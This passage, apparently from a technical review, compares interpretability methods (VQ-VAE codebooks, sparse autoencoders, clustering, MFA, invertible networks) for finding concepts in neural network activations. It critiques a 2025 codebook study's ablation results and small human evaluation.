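A vector-quantised VAE (VQ-VAE) replaces the encoder's continuous output with the nearest vector from a fixed list, called a codebook, and the decoder works from that vector. The units are the codebook entries. They have no axes to rotate, but one code can carry very little information, at most 8.6 bits with 400 entries.

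Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, used a codebook of this size to predict a language model's layer 12 activations from its layer 8 activations. To test the codes, they removed the most important one from the representation of a whole text and measured how often a small classifier still labelled the text correctly. Lower accuracy is supposed to mean the code mattered more.

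| Data and model | VQ-VAE | Clustering | SAE, 2,048 units | SAE, 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | 7.8% | 62.7% | 22.7% | 87.1% |
| Film reviews, BERT | 66.9% | 77.6% | 86.5% | 87.1% |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | 64.6% | 56.3% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Toxic comments, BERT | 73.6% | 75.8% | 89.4% | 89.3% |

The VQ-VAE did best in three of the four cases, but the 7.8% accuracy is suspicious. The reviews are either positive or negative, so a classifier with no relevant information should be right about half the time. Being wrong 92% of the time means that the edit made most representations look like the opposite class. The large gap between the two SAEs in the same row is another reason to be careful with this measure.

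The human study is more encouraging. Fourteen people saw a cloud of the words assigned to a code or cluster and guessed whether the language model had classified the review as positive or negative. They were right 78.2% of the time with the VQ-VAE's codes and 54.1% with clusters, barely better than chance. The study covered only 19 sentences and didn't include SAE units. The model's decoder also receives the encoder's original output along with the code, through what Garg and colleagues describe as a residual connection around the bottleneck, so an accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the codes contain the necessary information.

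Learning a codebook can be very close to ordinary clustering. *ProtoQuant* (2026) learns one for image classifiers while the rest of the network stays fixed. It assigns the features at each position to the entry with the highest cosine similarity and moves that entry towards them. Apart from using cosine similarity, this is the k-means problem. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) presents a similar method for language models as an alternative to clustering that needs less computation. In the ICE study, k-means units were recognised about as well as NMF's on two of the three networks, so simple codes may be readable on images too.

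### What each model counts as a unit

These models answer different questions, partly because their units are different kinds of object.

| Model | Unit | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|
| Invertible network | A group of coordinates tied to a concept the analyst chose | Image |
| SAE | A fixed direction, with a weight that is zero for most activations | Image and language |
| VAEase | A latent that can switch off for some activations | Language (also raw images) |
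| MFA | A region's centre, and a subspace that applies only there | Language |
| VQ-VAE | One entry in a codebook | Mainly language |

The differences matter most when concepts occur together. For a position that shows both fur and grass, an SAE can activate two units. A VQ-VAE assigns only one code to each position, so it needs a third code for the mixture. If ten concepts could each be present or absent independently, an SAE could represent them with ten units, but a codebook would need 1,024 entries to distinguish every combination. An MFA falls in between, because the directions within a region can account for some of the variation. Small patches from a single class probably contain far fewer combinations, which makes regions and codes more practical.

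The units also differ in how easily someone can calculate their effect on a class score. At the last block of ResNet-50, an SAE unit with direction *v* adds *v*·*w* times its average weight, as an NMF unit does. The calculation is even simpler for codes if the codebook entries themselves serve as the rebuilt activations, because each entry adds *v*·*w* times the share of positions assigned to it. The MFA adds a local term to this sum. With an invertible network, as with a VAE's non-linear decoder, the effect of changing one unit generally depends on the values of the others, so no single number describes it.

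ICE's matching task could compare most of these units on the same images, but it would need some adjustment. If a model assigns exactly one code to each position, a highlighted region has one right answer. In an SAE, several units may respond to the same region, so a participant who picked the "wrong" unit could still have understood that unit correctly.
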